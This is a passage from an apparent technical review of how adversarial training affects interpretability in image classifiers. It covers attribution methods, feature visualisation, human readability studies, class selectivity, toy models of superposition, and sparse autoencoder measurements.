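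Mixed labels seem to cause much of the damage. Won and colleagues trained one network on blended images with the label of the stronger image, and another on unblended images with blended labels. On CIFAR-10 the corrected score fell from 27.5 to 19.0 with blended images alone and to 13.4 with blended labels alone. On ImageNet it fell from 52.1 to 51.1 and 45.7, respectively. Blended labels teach the network to assign some probability to a class that is barely visible or, in the second experiment, absent from the picture. Adversarial training and ordinary augmentation don't do this, so the result is a poor guide to their effects. Won and colleagues also didn't test adversarially trained networks, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues tested mixing.

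The loss of faithfulness also depends on the attribution method. Won and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence, before and after further training that mixed patches. The average corrected score fell from 34.3 to between 31.2 and 33.5, depending on the training variant. With the variant that mixes patches from two different images, nearly all of the fall came from Grad-CAM, an attribution method that builds its map from the activations of a late layer. Its score dropped from 33.7 to 25.3, while SmoothGrad's rose slightly, from 43.8 to 44.6.

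## What single neurons respond to after robust training

An attribution map shows which pixels influenced a decision, but not what the network represents about them. Maps for two networks could both highlight a zebra's flank, one because a neuron responds to stripes and the other because a neuron responds to horse-like bodies. Researchers examine individual neurons to tell such cases apart.

Most networks in these studies are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small detectors at every position in the image. Each detector produces a grid of activations called a channel. Researchers usually average the grid into one number and treat the channel as a single neuron.

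### Feature visualisation and inversion

Feature visualisation uses activation maximisation, the gradient search described earlier, to draw a picture of what a neuron responds to. The starting image $x_0$ may be a photograph, plain grey or random noise. If $R_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on image $x$, the search aims for

$$x' = x_0 + \arg\max_{\delta} R_i(x_0+\delta)$$

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) ran this search on a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Both networks sorted photographs into nine broad groups of animals, and the search targeted neurons in the last layer before the class scores. In the standard network, the search easily raised the activations, but the pictures often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. In the robust network, the search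 produced recognisable motifs, and the motif for a given neuron was the same from different starting images. The test photographs that activated the neuron most also showed the motif. By stopping the search early, Engstrom and colleagues could add stripes or red limbs to a photograph while preserving its content.

Researchers can get better pictures from standard networks by randomly shifting and rotating the image between steps, or by restricting the search to plausible images. The robust network didn't need these methods, which add outside assumptions about what images look like and so make it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the neuron.

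Inversion applies the same idea to a whole layer. The program takes a source image $x_1$ and a target image $x_2$, and changes the source until its representation matches the target's:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta} \lVert R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

Suppose the source shows a dog and the target a crab. With a standard network, the final picture typically still looks like the dog, even though its representation nearly matches the crab's. With the robust network, the final picture looks like a crab. Inverting the robust network also worked for photographs from classes not in the training data.

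So far this evidence consists of example pictures, but Engstrom and colleagues also measured how close a source image's representation could get to a target's when they limited how much the source image could change. For the standard network, a small change was enough to bring the representations close together. For the robust network, they stayed well apart until the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training. This shows that adversarial training affects representations far outside the range of the training attacks. Whether the large changes are meaningful to people still has to be judged from the pictures.

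### Human tests of readability

Robust training can improve a neuron's feature visualisation without making the neuron easier to interpret. In the earlier two-pixel example, the ordinary and robust networks have different weights but give the same output on every real image. If we treat that output as a neuron, feature visualisation produces different pictures for the two networks because it depends on the weights. The ordinary neuron has weights of $(-1,\,3)$, so its visualisation darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, which gives a picture unlike any real image, while the robust neuron's visualisation is plausible. But a person who looked at the real images that activate each neuron most would learn the same thing about both.

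A test with people can separate the two explanations by comparing synthetic pictures with photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran such a test in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using nine image networks, including a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each channel, a participant saw nine reference images that activated it very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then decided which of two new photographs activated it more. The references were either photographs or synthetic pictures (feature visualisations).

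Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 channels at random from each network. For each network and each kind of reference, they recruited crowd workers until 63 had passed the attention checks. Each worker completed 40 trials, so 30 people judged each channel. Guessing would score 50%.

With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% for all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. With synthetic pictures, they scored significantly higher on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one, and higher than on any other network except GoogLeNet, a much older design. Photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic pictures, even for the robust network. Given the two-pixel example, we would expect these results if adversarial training mainly improved the synthetic pictures.

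Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as the increase in people's chance of predicting the model's behaviour correctly:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

Without reference images a participant could only guess, so a score of 80% corresponds to a utility of about 0.3. That figure applies only to photographs at the extremes of a channel's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation, scores fell sharply for the two networks they retested, and synthetic references became almost useless. Neither network was adversarially trained, so it is unknown whether robust training helps people predict a neuron's more ordinary activations.

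A follow-up replaced the participants with a program. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people, to match the new photographs to the references. For each new photograph, the program computes its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If $\Delta_+$ is this difference for the correct photograph and $\Delta_-$ for the other one, the estimated chance of a right answer is

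$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is. The average over 20 trials is the channel's score. These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ones, close to the ceiling of 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows.

With photographs as references, the average scores of 835 networks ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate networks tended to score lower. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 ranked below the standard one, although the trend would lead us to expect the opposite, since robust networks are usually less accurate. The gap can't be large, given the narrow range, and this is only one pair of networks, but the ranking doesn't support the idea that adversarial training makes neurons easier to interpret from photographs.

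### A shift towards shapes and simpler features

Two equally readable neurons may respond to different things. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether adversarial training changes what a network relies on. They used style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of another image, to remove most of the texture while keeping the outlines. They then used the altered images to test networks that had never trained on such images.

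A robust network is usually less accurate on clean photographs, and this alone might change how well it classifies unusual ones. As a control, Zhang and Zhu included an underfitted network, which is an ordinary network whose clean accuracy is as low as some robust networks'. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For repainted images, it includes only those that the network classified correctly before repainting. Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet are collections of photographs.

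| Training | Caltech-256: clean | Caltech-256: repainted | Tiny ImageNet: clean | Tiny ImageNet: repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83 | 17 | 72 | 7 |
| Underfitted | 69 | 10 | 60 | 7 |
| Adversarial, weakest pixel limit | 79 | 22 | 69 | 18 |
| Adversarial, strongest pixel limit | 66 | 20 | 54 | 19 |

The robust networks did better on both datasets, but the underfitted network did not, so low clean accuracy can't explain the gain. Training against the weakest attack produced nearly all of the gain. All the networks still failed on most repainted images, so the robust ones relied less on texture but still couldn't recognize shapes reliably.

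Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, tested standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among the images that each network labelled by either shape or texture, the robust networks chose the shape 67% of the time on average, and the standard ones 25%.

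They then used a method called Network Dissection to find out what the individual channels detect. It relies on images in which people have marked the regions that show each of about 1,400 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, textures and colours. If $A$ is the region where a channel is strongly active and $S$ is the region marked with a concept, the match is their overlap divided by their combined area:

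$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|A \cup S|}$$

For example, if a channel is active over 100 pixels, the marked dog covers 100 pixels, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. The concept with the highest score becomes the channel's label.

Chen and colleagues found that robust networks have fewer channels for objects, even though they rely on shape. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training increased the number of colour detectors by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, and reduced object detectors by 20% and part detectors by 26%. The changes were often largest in the later layers, where object detectors usually appear. Among the object detectors, simpler concepts replaced complex ones. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer channels for dogs and 13 fewer for cats, but 40 more for sky.

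Channels in the robust network also responded to slightly fewer concepts on average. Chen and colleagues found that a channel matched an average of 22.4 concepts with a score of at least 0.01, compared with 26.1 in the standard network. This is a small step towards monosemantic neurons, although the threshold is so low that many of these matches must be weak.

To see how the channels contribute to decisions, the researchers set each one to zero in turn and counted the answers that changed. In the standard AlexNet, removing a texture channel changed almost twice as many texture-based answers as shape-based ones. In the robust AlexNet, it changed about as many of one as the other. A channel labelled "striped" may therefore help the robust network find the edges of an object, and an analyst who relied on the label alone would misunderstand the channel's role. Robust training makes the neurons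 easier to label, but recognising a dog must then depend more on how the network combines them.

Adversarial training isn't the only cause of this shift. Chen and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained only on repainted photographs, a form of data augmentation. The network classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, and it too had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than a standard network. After further training on ordinary photographs, it classified images by texture 80% of the time and regained object and part detectors.

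These counts are compatible with the recognisable pictures in Engstrom and colleagues' paper, because a person can recognise a motif that isn't a whole object. The two motifs they name when describing their edited photographs are stripes, which are a texture, and red limbs, which are a coloured body part.

### Layers that resemble each other

In a standard network, different layers tend to do different work. Early layers detect edges and colours, and later layers detect objects. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, found that adversarial training weakens this specialisation. They compared layers using centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when two layers treat the same pairs of images as similar. With one row per image, one column per neuron, and the columns of both matrices $X$ and $Y$ shifted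 to have a mean of zero, the score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

In standard networks, layers formed blocks, and layers within a block resembled each other more than layers in different blocks. In robust networks the blocks were less distinct, and even distant layers resembled each other. Stronger attacks during training increased the effect, and making the network much wider hardly reduced it. Cianfarani and colleagues suggest that robust classification is harder, so it uses more of the network's capacity and leaves less room for the layers to differ.

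This finding fits the loss of object detectors in later layers, but it is not evidence about single neurons, because the score doesn't change when a representation is rotated. In the earlier table of whiskers and wheels, rotating the two features so that each neuron responds to both would leave the score at 1, but the neurons would no longer be readable. The finding does suggest that an analyst following a decision through the layers of a robust network would find fewer distinct stages. Similarity scores don't show whether that makes the analysis harder or just shorter.

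### Class selectivity and two kinds of robustness

The experiments so far change the training and then look at the neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, also worked in the other direction, by changing the neurons and then measuring robustness. They controlled class selectivity, which measures how strongly a neuron favours one class over the others:

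$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation over all the other classes. A neuron with a mean of 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for the other classes has a selectivity of 0.8. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

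Selectivity only roughly measures how easy a neuron is to interpret. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A neuron that responded equally to all the animals and to none of the vehicles would be easy to describe, but its selectivity would be only 0.29. A highly selective neuron might respond to a single class because of a pattern that nobody can name.

Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises selectivity:

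$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The average selectivity $\mu_{SI}$ is taken over all layers except the last. A positive $\alpha$ makes neurons more selective, and a negative $\alpha$ makes them less so. The main experiment used 20 copies of a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet for each value of $\alpha$.

Lowering selectivity helped against natural corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Mean accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5% without the added term to a maximum of 17% at $\alpha=-2$, and accuracy improved on all 15 types of corruption. Raising selectivity slightly had no effect, and raising it further reduced accuracy. Under strong enough gradient-based attacks, however, the more selective networks kept more of their accuracy. A larger ResNet-50 and a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 gave broadly the same results, although strongly promoting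 selectivity severely reduced the smaller network's accuracy on clean images.

Robust training also changed the selectivity of single neurons, but the direction depended on the method. AugMix, a form of data augmentation that blends several altered versions of a picture, lowered selectivity, while adversarial training raised it, and stronger attacks raised it further.

Higher selectivity may be compatible with the loss of object detectors that Chen and colleagues reported. A detector for a simple colour or texture can be highly selective if that colour or texture is common in one class and rare in the rest. The narrower range of concepts per channel also points towards greater selectivity. This explanation is only plausible, because the two studies used different datasets and networks.

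### Why selectivity has opposite effects

Leavitt and Morcos explain the result by the number of directions in activation space that a perturbation affects. They subtracted a layer's activations for the perturbed images from its activations for the clean ones, then counted how many directions they needed to capture 95% of the variation in the differences. If a perturbation only changed the activations of the same two neurons, the count would be at most two, however large the changes were.

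In the early layers, less selective networks had higher-dimensional representations, and perturbations changed them in more directions. Attacks increased the number of directions much more than natural corruptions did. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that spreading information over many neurons gives an attacker more ways to disrupt the network.

Spreading information across many neurons would help against corruption for the same reason that random noise did little harm in the earlier example with many weak features. Independent disturbances largely cancel when the next layer averages the neurons. Spreading would not protect against an attacker, who can push all the neurons in the same direction. A single neuron would have no such protection against either corruption or attacks.

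Leavitt and Morcos found two further differences that may explain why spreading makes attacks more effective. The outputs of less selective networks changed more in response to small changes in the input. Their neurons were also more uniform, both from image to image and within a layer, in how easily a change in the pixels could alter their activation. A highly selective neuron may react strongly on some images and barely on others, so an attacker can't rely on it.

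The evidence that selectivity affects robustness is stronger than the evidence that dimensionality does, because Leavitt and Morcos set the level of selectivity themselves but only observed the number of dimensions that came with it. They caution that their results may not extend beyond convolutional image classifiers. Selectivity also made no difference on a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, so it doesn't affect every kind of robustness.

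These results suggest that the relationship between robustness and readable neurons depends on the kind of robustness. When readability is measured by class selectivity, robustness to corruption trades off against having single neurons that stand for one thing, while robustness to attack is associated with having them. An engineer who wants both kinds of robustness would therefore face a conflict even without caring about interpretability.

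Later work explores whether cleaner neurons might themselves bring robustness. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) looks at a different kind of robustness, resistance to poor training data. It compares polysemantic and monosemantic features when a network that has already learned general features is trained further on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In one experiment, this further training used only 10%, 20% or 50% of the images. The monosemantic features gave lower accuracy on the training images but higher accuracy on new ones, a sign of less overfitting, and the advantage grew as the training set shrank.

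In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of the training labels with random wrong ones. The monosemantic features again did better, by up to 11.9% when many labels were wrong. The researchers kept the features monosemantic by using a non-negative form of training. That restriction might limit overfitting by itself, regardless of whether the neurons are interpretable. The experiment also doesn't test resistance to attacks, because wrong labels alter the training data but leave the images intact. A direct link between monosemantic features and resistance to attacks would need a mechanism, such as less interference between overlapping features.

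## Why overlapping features make small networks fragile

Interference could be such a mechanism, because an attacker can combine the effects of many small overlaps into one large error. If adversarial training defends against this by reducing the overlap, it should also make the features easier to tell apart. Researchers have tested the idea most directly in very small networks, where they can choose the features and measure every overlap.

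### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to pass a list of $n$ features through a layer of only $m$ neurons and then rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each entry of $x$ is one feature. It equals zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the hidden layer. Training reduces the squared difference between $x'$ and $x$.

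The matrix $W^\top W$ contains all the overlaps. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $W_i\cdot W_j$, the amount that one unit of feature $j$ adds to the readout of feature $i$. The first row is $(1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$ without superposition and looks more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots)$ with it.

The columns also show how many features the network represents. A represented feature has a column of length close to 1, and an unrepresented one has a column of length close to 0. The sum of the squared lengths is therefore roughly the number of represented features, and dividing it by the number of neurons gives

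$$\text{features per dimension} = \frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

A value above 1 means that the layer is in superposition.

An example with two features and one neuron shows why sparse features favour superposition. The network could use $W = (1, -1)$, which places the features in opposite directions. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then $h = 0.8$ and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.8) = 0.8$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.8) = 0$, both correct. The outputs are also correct if only the second feature is active. If both are active at 0.8, they cancel, and both outputs are wrongly zero.

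The alternative is to give the neuron to the first feature and always output the average value of the second. If each feature is active with probability $p = 1 - S$, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{shared neuron: } \frac{p^2}{3}, \qquad \text{second feature left out: } \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Sharing gives the smaller error whenever $p$, the probability that each feature is active, is below 4/7. When each feature is active 5% of the time, the error from sharing is about 19 times smaller, because the two features are almost never active together.

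The ReLU is essential here because it removes the negative readout of the inactive feature. Shi and colleagues note that a linear readout of two features stored in one dimension leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however sparse the features are. A negative bias $b$ pushes the effects of small positive overlaps below zero, so the ReLU removes those too.

Elhage and colleagues saw these arrangements form during training. With five features and two neurons, the network represented only the two most important features when all of them were usually active. At 80% sparsity it represented four, arranged in two "antipodal pairs", with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

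### How an attacker exploits the overlap

Suppose a target feature is absent from an input and its direction overlaps those of 50 other features by 0.1 each. An attacker who raises each of the 50 by 0.1 shifts the target's readout by $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, even though the target is still absent. If the 50 changes have the same size but random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $\sqrt{50} \times 0.01$, or about 0.07.

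A bias of −0.2 would suppress nearly all the random shifts, as well as the interference from any single feature at full strength, which is only 0.1. But it would reduce the attacker's shift only to 0.3. A network can therefore work almost perfectly on ordinary sparse inputs and still produce an output for a feature that isn't there when an attacker chooses the input.

How much the overlap helps an attacker depends on how we limit the attack. If no feature may change by more than 0.1, changing the target alone shifts its readout by 0.1, and using the overlaps as well raises this to 0.6. Suppose we instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.71, the combined length of fifty changes of 0.1. The attacker can then shift the readout by 0.71 by changing only the target, and by at most 0.87 by also using the overlaps, so the overlap adds much less.

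For this second kind of limit, the best attack on feature $i$ points along row $i$ of $W^\top W$. If all the feature directions have length 1 and the attack has length $\epsilon$, the squared shift is

$$\epsilon^2\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2\Big)$$

The bracketed term is 1.5 in the example. If the features spread evenly over the layer, this term equals the number of features per dimension, so squared error under attack should rise in proportion to that number.

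Elhage and colleagues' experiments fit this calculation. They allowed attacks up to 10% as long as the average input, computed the best attack on each feature, and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data wouldn't necessarily help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited sparse data. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how far superposition explains attacks on real networks, since there are other good explanations.

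### Attacks on a toy classifier

When the task is to copy the input, a change to the input arguably changes the right answer too. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a toy classifier. The input lists the evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network passes this input through $m$ neurons and outputs a score for each class. The experimenters can recompute the correct label after any change, so they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct label.

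When there were as many neurons as classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer neurons, accuracy under attack fell steeply. The table gives the percentage of attacked inputs that the network classified correctly. This can be below 100% even when no attack succeeds, because the network misclassified some inputs before any attack.

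| Size of layer | 1 class per neuron | 2 classes per neuron | 3 classes per neuron | 4 classes per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 neurons | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Adding classes might make the task harder by itself, but that can't explain most of the decline. Accuracy under attack was 87.2% with ten classes in five neurons, but 11.1% with only eight classes in two neurons.

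Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best attack from the network's weights. To turn class $j$ into class $k$, it changes the input in the direction

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ maps the input to the neurons and $w_c$ is the direction that the network uses to score class $c$. Attacks found by projected gradient descent matched this direction closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0.

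This match doesn't by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability, because the formula holds for any linear network. Superposition does change which inputs the attack uses. If the class directions are at right angles, the attack only raises the evidence for class $k$ and lowers it for class $j$, which genuinely moves the input towards class $k$. If they overlap, the attack also changes the evidence for unrelated classes. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class.

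They also proved that rotating all the directions together leaves the best attacks unchanged. Such a rotation can turn monosemantic neurons into polysemantic ones, as in the earlier example of whiskers and wheels. In this model, vulnerability therefore depends on the overlap between features, not on whether single neurons are interpretable. So interference doesn't directly explain Leavitt and Morcos's finding that networks with more selective neurons resisted attacks better.

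Superposition is enough to make these toy networks vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that it is necessary. They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer of adjustable width just before the class scores. Accuracy under attack stayed between 11.5% and 13.8%, whether that layer had five classes per neuron or one. Reducing the number of classes per neuron in that layer barely protected the classifiers, so they must have had other weaknesses.

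### Less overlap after adversarial training

If overlap causes vulnerability, training against attacks should reduce overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that it did in a brief test, but they needed attacks with up to 80% of the input's length to remove superposition completely. Gorton and Lewis studied the effect in more detail in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), using 100 equally important features and 20 neurons.

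They first trained 30 ordinary networks on features that were active between 10% and 100% of the time. Their attack added a little noise to the input, so that inactive ReLUs wouldn't block the gradient, and then took a single gradient step 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but dipped sharply where the features formed antipodal pairs.

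The ReLU may explain the dip. In an antipodal pair, at most one of the two outputs can be positive, so a push along their shared direction spoils only one output at a time. In a more crowded arrangement, the same push can raise several outputs at once. Gorton and Lewis don't offer this explanation, but they suggest that some arrangements are more vulnerable than others with the same number of features per dimension. The dip also seems to depend on the attack. When they used the attack of Elhage and colleagues instead, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99, which suggests that any dip was small.

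Networks at different sparsities are trained on different data, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should be harder to attack because fewer ReLUs are active, so the difference in data would hide the trend rather than create it. Their second experiment avoids the problem by comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks at the same sparsity.

The robust networks were trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, they were less vulnerable to attack and had fewer features per dimension than the ordinary networks. In the networks whose overlaps were plotted, adversarial training roughly halved the mean interference between different features, and the remaining features kept a very similar arrangement.

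The robust networks also resisted attacks better than their number of features per dimension would predict, so adversarial training must do more than lower that number. It may, for example, arrange the features in less vulnerable ways.

Neither measure shows clearly whether the robust networks represent fewer features. If training made every column of $W$ 10% shorter, the sum of squared lengths and every overlap would fall by 19%, but the network would still represent the same features at the same angles. Adversarial training could plausibly shorten the columns, because it penalises strong responses to small changes. Settling this requires counting the individual features.

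### Robust and non-robust features

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, counted dropped features, again with 100 features and 20 neurons, treating a feature as dropped if its column was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsities tested, from 0.78 to 0.90. Elimadi chose this range because both kinds of network dropped most features at a sparsity of 0.7 or less and represented all of them at 0.98 or more. So adversarial training doesn't always remove features, even in the toy model.

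Elimadi's explanation is that adversarial training drops "non-robust" features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the layer. The term comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider inputs $x$ with a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

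$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

The weak features in the earlier example from Tsipras and colleagues are useful but non-robust, so adversarial training shifted the classifier away from them.

To show that real images contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each picture, they chose a new class at random and added a faint perturbation that made a standard classifier assign the picture to that class. They then labelled the picture with the new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "ship".

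A new classifier trained only on these pictures correctly labelled 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Accuracy was still 43.7% when the new label depended on the old one, so that a classifier relying on the visible content would consistently choose the wrong class. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

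Researchers still dispute what those patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that robustness depends on how a network represents a feature, so the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another. If so, a network could make a feature robust by moving its direction away from the directions of other features, without having to drop it.

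### A test with known features

To find out which features adversarial training drops, Elimadi built data with 30 features meant to be robust, with values up to 6.0, and 70 meant to be non-robust, with values up to 0.2. At all four sparsities, the adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The ordinary networks dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90, so small size alone did not eliminate the non-robust features there.

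But this setup makes the network almost certain to drop the non-robust features under adversarial training. The training loss squares the errors, so failing to reproduce a robust feature at full strength adds 900 times as much to the loss as failing to reproduce a non-robust one. When the sparsity is 0.90, an attacker could also change a non-robust feature by more than four times its largest natural value, because the attack's length is 10% of the average input's, or about 0.9.

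The result shows that adversarial training can remove features that are tiny compared with the attack, but not that the dividing line in real data falls between robust and non-robust features. Elimadi acknowledges that the data only approximate the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, which concern classification, whereas this network copies its input. A more informative experiment would give the features a continuous range of sizes and check whether the cut-off between removed and retained features changes with the strength of the attack.

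Elimadi's first experiment also poses a problem for the explanation. All 100 features had the same size and sparsity, so the data contained no separate class of non-robust features, yet adversarial training still dropped some of the 100. Which ones it dropped presumably depended on the random starting weights and on how the feature directions ended up arranged. This fits the view that robustness depends partly on how the network represents features.

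Elimadi also suggests that the lost features are dropped because they interfere more with the others. The evidence for this is weak, because the paper defines the interference matrix as $WW^\top$, a 20 × 20 matrix that compares neurons. Comparing features requires $W^\top W$, which is 100 × 100. However, the text refers to interference between feature columns, so the error may be only in the formula.

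Even with the correct matrix, Elimadi's scaling of the weights before measuring interference would exaggerate the interference involving dropped features. A dropped feature has a column close to zero. If its column has length 0.005 and points the same way as a kept feature's column of length 1, the two overlap by only 0.005. Scaling both columns to length 1 raises the overlap to 1, although the network hardly responds to the dropped feature. The measurement also comes after training, when the column may have shrunk for some other reason, so it can't show that interference caused the network to drop the feature.

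### Easier to read because there is less to read

If adversarial training works by dropping features, a robust network is easier to interpret partly because it represents less. In Elimadi's synthetic test at a sparsity of 0.90, the ordinary network represented 100 features with 20 neurons, or five per neuron. The robust network represented 30, or 1.5 per neuron. An analyst studying the robust network would have far fewer overlapping directions to separate but could learn nothing about the other 70 features.

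Whether this is a loss depends on which features are missing. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as patterns that people can't perceive, and they argue that no explanation of a network that relies on such patterns can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. If so, removing these features would make such explanations possible but reduce accuracy somewhat. In Elimadi's test, however, the dropped features were simply the small ones. An engineer would understand a faint feature such as a hairline crack in a photograph of a bridge, and would want the network to represent it.

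A fair comparison would measure only whether the features that both networks represent overlap less after adversarial training. The halved interference that Gorton and Lewis report could come from less overlap among these shared features, from the loss of other features, or from both. Larger networks may also behave differently. Gorton and Lewis found signs of reduced superposition in adversarially trained ResNet-18 image classifiers, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training can increase the number of features in networks with more capacity. Elimadi's explanation would not predict this increase.

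## Superposition in trained image networks

Researchers don't have a list of the features in a network trained on photographs, as they do for a toy model, so they can't count the features in a layer or measure the angles between the features' directions.

The final weights of a classifier are a partial exception, because they contain one direction for each class. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 neurons, so some class directions must overlap. In their CIFAR-10 classifiers with a narrow layer before the class scores, the overlap between class directions (average absolute cosine similarity) was 0.61 when that layer had two neurons and 0.12 when it had ten.

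The overlaps also predicted the side effects of attacks. One attack that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". Across many attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on such uninvolved classes was 0.89 when there were two neurons and 0.16 when there were ten. Stevinson and colleagues left the question of how adversarial training changes these overlaps to future work. Their method also doesn't work on the inner layers, where the features have no labels.

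For inner layers, researchers train a sparse autoencoder and use one of its properties as a proxy for superposition, such as how well it reconstructs the activations or how evenly it spreads its activity over its dictionary.

### Reconstruction error in robust ImageNet networks

Gorton and Lewis compared four ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. One was a standard network, and the other three were trained against attacks with a Euclidean length of up to 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of each network's four main stages, using dictionaries with eight times as many entries as the stage had neurons. In the main comparison, the autoencoders kept only the 8, 16 or 32 most active entries for each input.

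Reconstruction error depends on the size of the activations, so Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations using that network's mean and standard deviation. The more robust networks had lower reconstruction errors at all three sparsity levels. Gorton and Lewis plotted the errors but did not report the values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

They interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition. When a layer represents more features, the autoencoder has more to learn, and more features are likely to be active on any one input. If an image patch activates 12 features and the autoencoder can use only 8 entries, the autoencoder has to leave out some information. Overlapping directions also make it harder to identify which features are active.

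The paper describes its networks as ResNet-18s but gives the widths of their four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512, so either the name or the reported widths are wrong. The comparison between robustness levels still works if all four networks had the same design, but their capacity is uncertain by a factor of four.

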